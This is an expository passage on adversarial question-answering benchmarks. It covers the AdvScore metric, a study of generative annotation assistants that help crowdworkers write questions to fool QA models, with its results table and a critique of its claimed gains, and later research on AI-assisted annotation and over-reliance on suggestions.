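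A question like that might defeat most people too, and vMER doesn't measure this. It requires that a question be valid, but it doesn't take into account how often other people would get it right. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score that does, called AdvScore. It starts with a statistical model, common in educational testing, that estimates the skill of each person or computer and the difficulty of each question from who answered what correctly. The score for a question is

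AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

where μ is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance. The bonus κ rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones, and δ is a penalty for questions on which expert humans vary, which often means that the question is ambiguous. If a person has an 80% chance and a model 50%, μ is 0.3. With κ at 0.5 and δ at 0.2, the score is 0.375. A negative score means that the question is easier for models.

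*Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025) illustrates the penalty with a question about the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. People answered correctly 67% of the time and models 8%, but the question scored only 0.188 because the sky has several colours and the experts' answers varied.

Sung and colleagues applied the score to four adversarial datasets. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores, meaning they were now easier for models than for people. TrickMe was the most adversarial in 2020, but its score had fallen sharply by 2024. AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues created, scored highest at 0.31. They did not score AdversarialQA, but existing results allow a cruder comparison. On D_RoBERTa, ELECTRA trained with SynQA had an F1 of 63.2 and people had 73.7, so the model was only 10.5 points behind people, although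 it was about 37 points short of a perfect score.

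## Do generative assistants help people write adversarial questions?

Bartolo and colleagues objected that SynQA's questions might lack variety without new human input, and might not transfer to other models. Their next method, the generative annotation assistant (GAA), therefore brought people back into the process.

### Writing a question with an assistant

The assistant is a BART generator like the one in SynQA, so it needs a passage and an answer. One passage in the study is about the Boston Bruins, an ice hockey team. According to the passage, the captain, Zdeno Chara, hit a shot at 105.4 mph, the fastest the league had measured at the time, and has since broken that record three times.

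An annotator highlights "105.4 mph" and presses a "Generate Question" button. Suppose the assistant suggests "How fast was Zdeno Chara's shot?" (this question and the edit below are invented examples). The model in the loop would easily find the answer. The annotator could change the question to "Which speed has the captain since beaten three times?", request another suggestion, or write something unrelated. If the model then selects the wrong span and other workers confirm that the question is valid, the annotator earns a bonus. Annotators could also submit questions that the model answered correctly, which the "Beat the AI" protocol had not allowed.

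In some settings, annotators also received an answer prompt. SAL, SynQA's answer selector, proposed a span as the answer, and the assistant generated a question for it. Annotators could still change both, but their job was closer to checking a question than writing one.

The assistants used nucleus sampling instead of SynQA's beam search to get more varied suggestions. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the smallest group of likely candidates whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 75%. The software generated many suggestions in advance so that annotators rarely had to wait.

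### Which suggestion comes first?

Bartolo and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the suggestions:

- Likelihood ordering starts with the question to which the generator gives the highest probability. These questions tend to be fluent and simple.
- Adversarial ordering starts with the question on which the question answering model does worst, measured by the word overlap between its answer and the intended one.
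- Uncertainty ordering starts with the question on which the question answering model is least confident in its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Adversarial ordering favours hard questions but also faulty ones, because a model is unlikely to give the intended answer to a question that doesn't lead to it. So the SynQA generator's question about who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor would probably rank near the top. SynQA can only discard or relabel such a question, but an annotator can change it to "Whom did John Simm replace as the Master?", to which the intended answer, "Derek Jacobi", is correct. The researchers thought repairing a confusing suggestion might be more productive than making a good but easy one harder.

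### The experiment

The study compared twenty settings:

- two baselines without an assistant, one standard and one adversarial;
- three standard settings with an assistant trained on SQuAD, one for each ordering;
- nine adversarial settings, which combined the three orderings with assistants trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both;
- six adversarial settings with answer prompts, which combined the three orderings with assistants trained on AdversarialQA or on both datasets.

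The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to settings, all of which used the same pool of about 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers collected 2,000 validated questions in each setting. The model in the loop was ELECTRA trained with SynQA. To measure downstream performance, the researchers trained a new ELECTRA model on each setting's questions.

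Without an assistant, standard questions took a median of 57.2 seconds each and had a vMER of 0.63%, compared with 61.5 seconds and 1.86% for adversarial ones. The small difference in time makes sense because annotators didn't have to keep trying until they fooled the model.

The adversarial questions were also better training data for MRQA, with higher scores on all twelve datasets and an average F1 of 58.8 compared with 52.0. Kaushik and colleagues had found the opposite on most of MRQA. One likely reason is that they trained on questions that had fooled the model, while this study kept every valid question. Only about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions fooled ELECTRA, so most of the benefit probably came from failed attempts to fool it. The small training sets may also have exaggerated the difference, which shrank from 6.8 points to 4.0 when the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions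 to each set.

### Speed and fooling rates

The table shows the two baselines and eight of the eighteen settings with an assistant. "Time per success" is the researchers' own figure for the time per valid question that fools the model. It is higher than the median time divided by vMER. The last three columns are F1 scores.

| Setting (assistant's training data, ordering) | Time per question | vMER | Time per success | D_BERT | D_RoBERTa | MRQA |
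|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 11,537 s | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard (SQuAD, likelihood) | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 8,708 s | 25.3 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Standard (SQuAD, adversarial) | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 1,760 s | 26.1 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial (SQuAD, adversarial) | 62.6 s | 4.66% | 1,750 s | 27.7 | 24.2 | 55.0 |
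| Adversarial (AdversarialQA, likelihood) | 54.2 s | 3.09% | 2,458 s | 36.9 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial (AdversarialQA, adversarial) | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s | 34.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| With answer prompts (AdversarialQA, likelihood) | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| With answer prompts (AdversarialQA, adversarial) | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| With answer prompts (both, adversarial) | 56.3 s | 9.53% | 785 s | 35.5 | 29.3 | 55.5 |

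In standard collection, where annotators had no model to fool, likelihood ordering cut the time per question by 34.4% and left vMER almost unchanged. Adversarial ordering saved very little time but raised vMER to 4.02%, more than twice the rate of unassisted annotators who were trying to fool the model. The software had already searched for questions that the model got wrong and listed them first, so vMER with this ordering reflects that search as well as the annotators' skill.

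In adversarial collection without answer prompts, all nine assistants raised the validated model error rate (vMER), but six slowed annotators down. The three that saved time all used likelihood ordering. Reading and fixing a confusing suggestion apparently takes about as long as writing a question from scratch, or longer.

All six settings that used answer prompts beat the adversarial baseline on both speed and vMER. The best took about 11 minutes (668 seconds) per success, compared with 81 minutes for the baseline. The linguists in the 2022 competition needed about 26 minutes, though under different rules.

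Annotators did not use the assistant for every question. Without answer prompts, they requested an average of 0.73 suggestions per question, so they must have written at least 27% of the questions without requesting any. With answer prompts, the average was 0.91, so the share was at least 9%. The researchers did not report how often annotators submitted a suggestion unchanged, so it is hard to tell how much human input the finished questions contain.

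### Where the headline gains come from

The paper's main claims are that generative annotation assistants speed up annotation by more than 30%, raise the validated model error rate (vMER) more than fivefold, and improve downstream performance. In adversarial collection, no single setting was best on all three measures.

An assistant trained on AdversarialQA, with likelihood ordering and answer prompts, produced the largest speed-up, 37.4%, and the largest downstream gains, 6.1 F1 points on D_BERT and 3.8 on D_RoBERTa. Its validated model error rate (vMER) was 5.63%, about three times the baseline. The highest vMER, 9.53%, came from an assistant trained on both datasets, with adversarial ordering and answer prompts, but that setting was only 8% faster than the baseline and gained 1.3 F1 points on D_BERT.

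One setting, which used AdversarialQA training, adversarial ordering and answer prompts, came fairly close to combining the gains. Annotators were 28% faster, vMER was 9.46%, and F1 rose by 2.0 points on D_BERT and 3.4 on D_RoBERTa.

The fivefold figure is also imprecise because the baseline had only about 37 successes. If the questions were independent, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 7.3. Choosing the best of fifteen settings also makes the estimate somewhat too high. Validators agreed with one another only moderately, and a faulty question they miss can count as fooling the model. Adversarial ordering also shows annotators more faulty questions.

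The largest speed-up saves 23 seconds per question. At the $10 to $13 an hour that workers earned in the "Beat the AI" project, that time is worth 6 to 8 cents, compared with a total cost of 75 cents per question in that project. Whoever runs the project saves this money only by paying workers less per question, and other people still have to check the results.

### Are the assisted questions better training data?

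All fifteen adversarial settings with an assistant did worse than the adversarial baseline on both D_BiDAF and MRQA. On MRQA, they averaged 56.1, compared with 58.8 for the baseline. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to every training set, including the baseline's, put ten of the fifteen ahead of the baseline on D_BiDAF. On MRQA, it narrowed the gap, but only two settings beat the baseline.

The SQuAD questions increased the fastest adversarial setting's lead over the baseline to 9.3 points on D_BERT and 4.6 on D_RoBERTa, and left it only 0.4 points behind on MRQA. This is the best evidence that an assistant can save time without making the data worse.

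A high vMER did not reliably indicate useful data. Across the sixteen adversarial settings, including the baseline, the correlation between vMER and F1 on MRQA was about −0.6. Bartolo and colleagues treated vMER as a sign of diversity, but many questions could all fool a model in the same way. They did not directly measure how varied the assisted questions were, and they trained only ELECTRA models on them. So the study doesn't show whether GAAs overcome either of the two objections to SynQA.

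The gains on hard questions also depended on already having adversarial data to train the assistant. With an assistant trained only on SQuAD, F1 on both D_BERT and D_RoBERTa was lower than with no assistant. An assistant trained on AdversarialQA did better, but its training questions came from the same project as those two test sets, so it may have passed on their style.

Anyone who can build such an assistant could also train a question answering model directly on AdversarialQA. ELECTRA scored 63.2 on D_RoBERTa when trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and SynQA, about twice the 30.7 it scored after training on the best 2,000 assisted questions alone. In practice, a project would add new questions to the data it already had, but the researchers didn't test whether assisted questions would still help in that case.

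### Later assistants

Newer language models can draft examples from written instructions, so an assistant no longer needs training on thousands of adversarial questions. An early example is WANLI, a 2022 natural language inference dataset. In *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023) report that WANLI combined text generated by GPT-3 with human evaluation, and that training on it produced more effective models.

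The closest later experiment to the GAA study is *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which is about cultural knowledge. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to write multiple-choice questions that would fool GPT-3.5, with or without help. In the assisted group, a language model turned a short description into a full question and later gave hints for making it harder. The first draft took 162 seconds with help and 183 without, not a significant difference. Nine models averaged 51.4% on the assisted questions and 54.3% on the others, but the two strongest models scored about one point higher on the assisted ones. The clearest benefit was that assisted writers agreed more strongly that the system had sparked their creativity.

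The same group then used this approach to build a larger test, *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Drafting questions with a model still leaves people with a lot of checking to do. Of the more than 3,600 questions collected, only 1,696 passed the researchers' review and had at least four of five annotators agree on an answer.

Time savings have varied with the task. In *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced annotators labelled opinions in restaurant reviews 30.5% faster with a model's suggestions, but the study did not test whether their labels were as good. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, producing exam questions took 24.5 person-hours with ChatGPT and 96 without. Nearly all the savings came from writing, since expert review took 15 hours for the AI questions and 17 for the human ones.

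In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in conversations about topics such as vaccination. AI suggestions did not save them time. On the main dataset, each passage took 54 seconds without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them. An extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful may explain some or all of the increase.

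Questions drafted by a model can be difficult but poor, even after people edit them. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave 73 doctors 30 questions drafted by ChatGPT and edited by educators, and 30 written by educators alone. The doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on the ChatGPT set and 21.1 on the educators' set, but the ChatGPT set measured ability less reliably (0.38 compared with 0.60, where 1 is best). Stronger candidates were more likely than weaker ones to answer wrongly on six of the ChatGPT questions, compared with three of the educators' questions. Questions written with a generative assistant could likewise have a high vMER and still be poor.

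People may also accept suggestions too readily. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, overlap between the crowd's majority labels and GPT-4's suggestions rose from 40% to more than 80% once workers could see the suggestions. Grading GPT-4 against those labels raised its F1 from 0.47 to 0.79. The risk is probably lower in extractive question answering, where validators can check each answer against the passage. Experts make this mistake too. Medical specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, and corrected an error because of good advice in only 29.

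As a precaution, *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own labelling judgment. Doing the same with a GAA would defeat much of its purpose, since the annotator would already have written the question. Paying for originality may be more practical. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 600 people in total. Editing restored much of the variety missing from AI drafts, though assisted texts were still more alike than unassisted ones. Participants who could earn a bonus for originality copied less of the AI's text, and in the larger trial their writing was significantly more varied. The bonus for fooling the model may have a similar effect, because it gives annotators a reason to improve an easy suggestion before they submit it.

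The GAA experiment would be harder to repeat today because workers in the unassisted group might secretly use a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share of researchers whose workers used them is probably higher, since there is no reliable way to detect this use.
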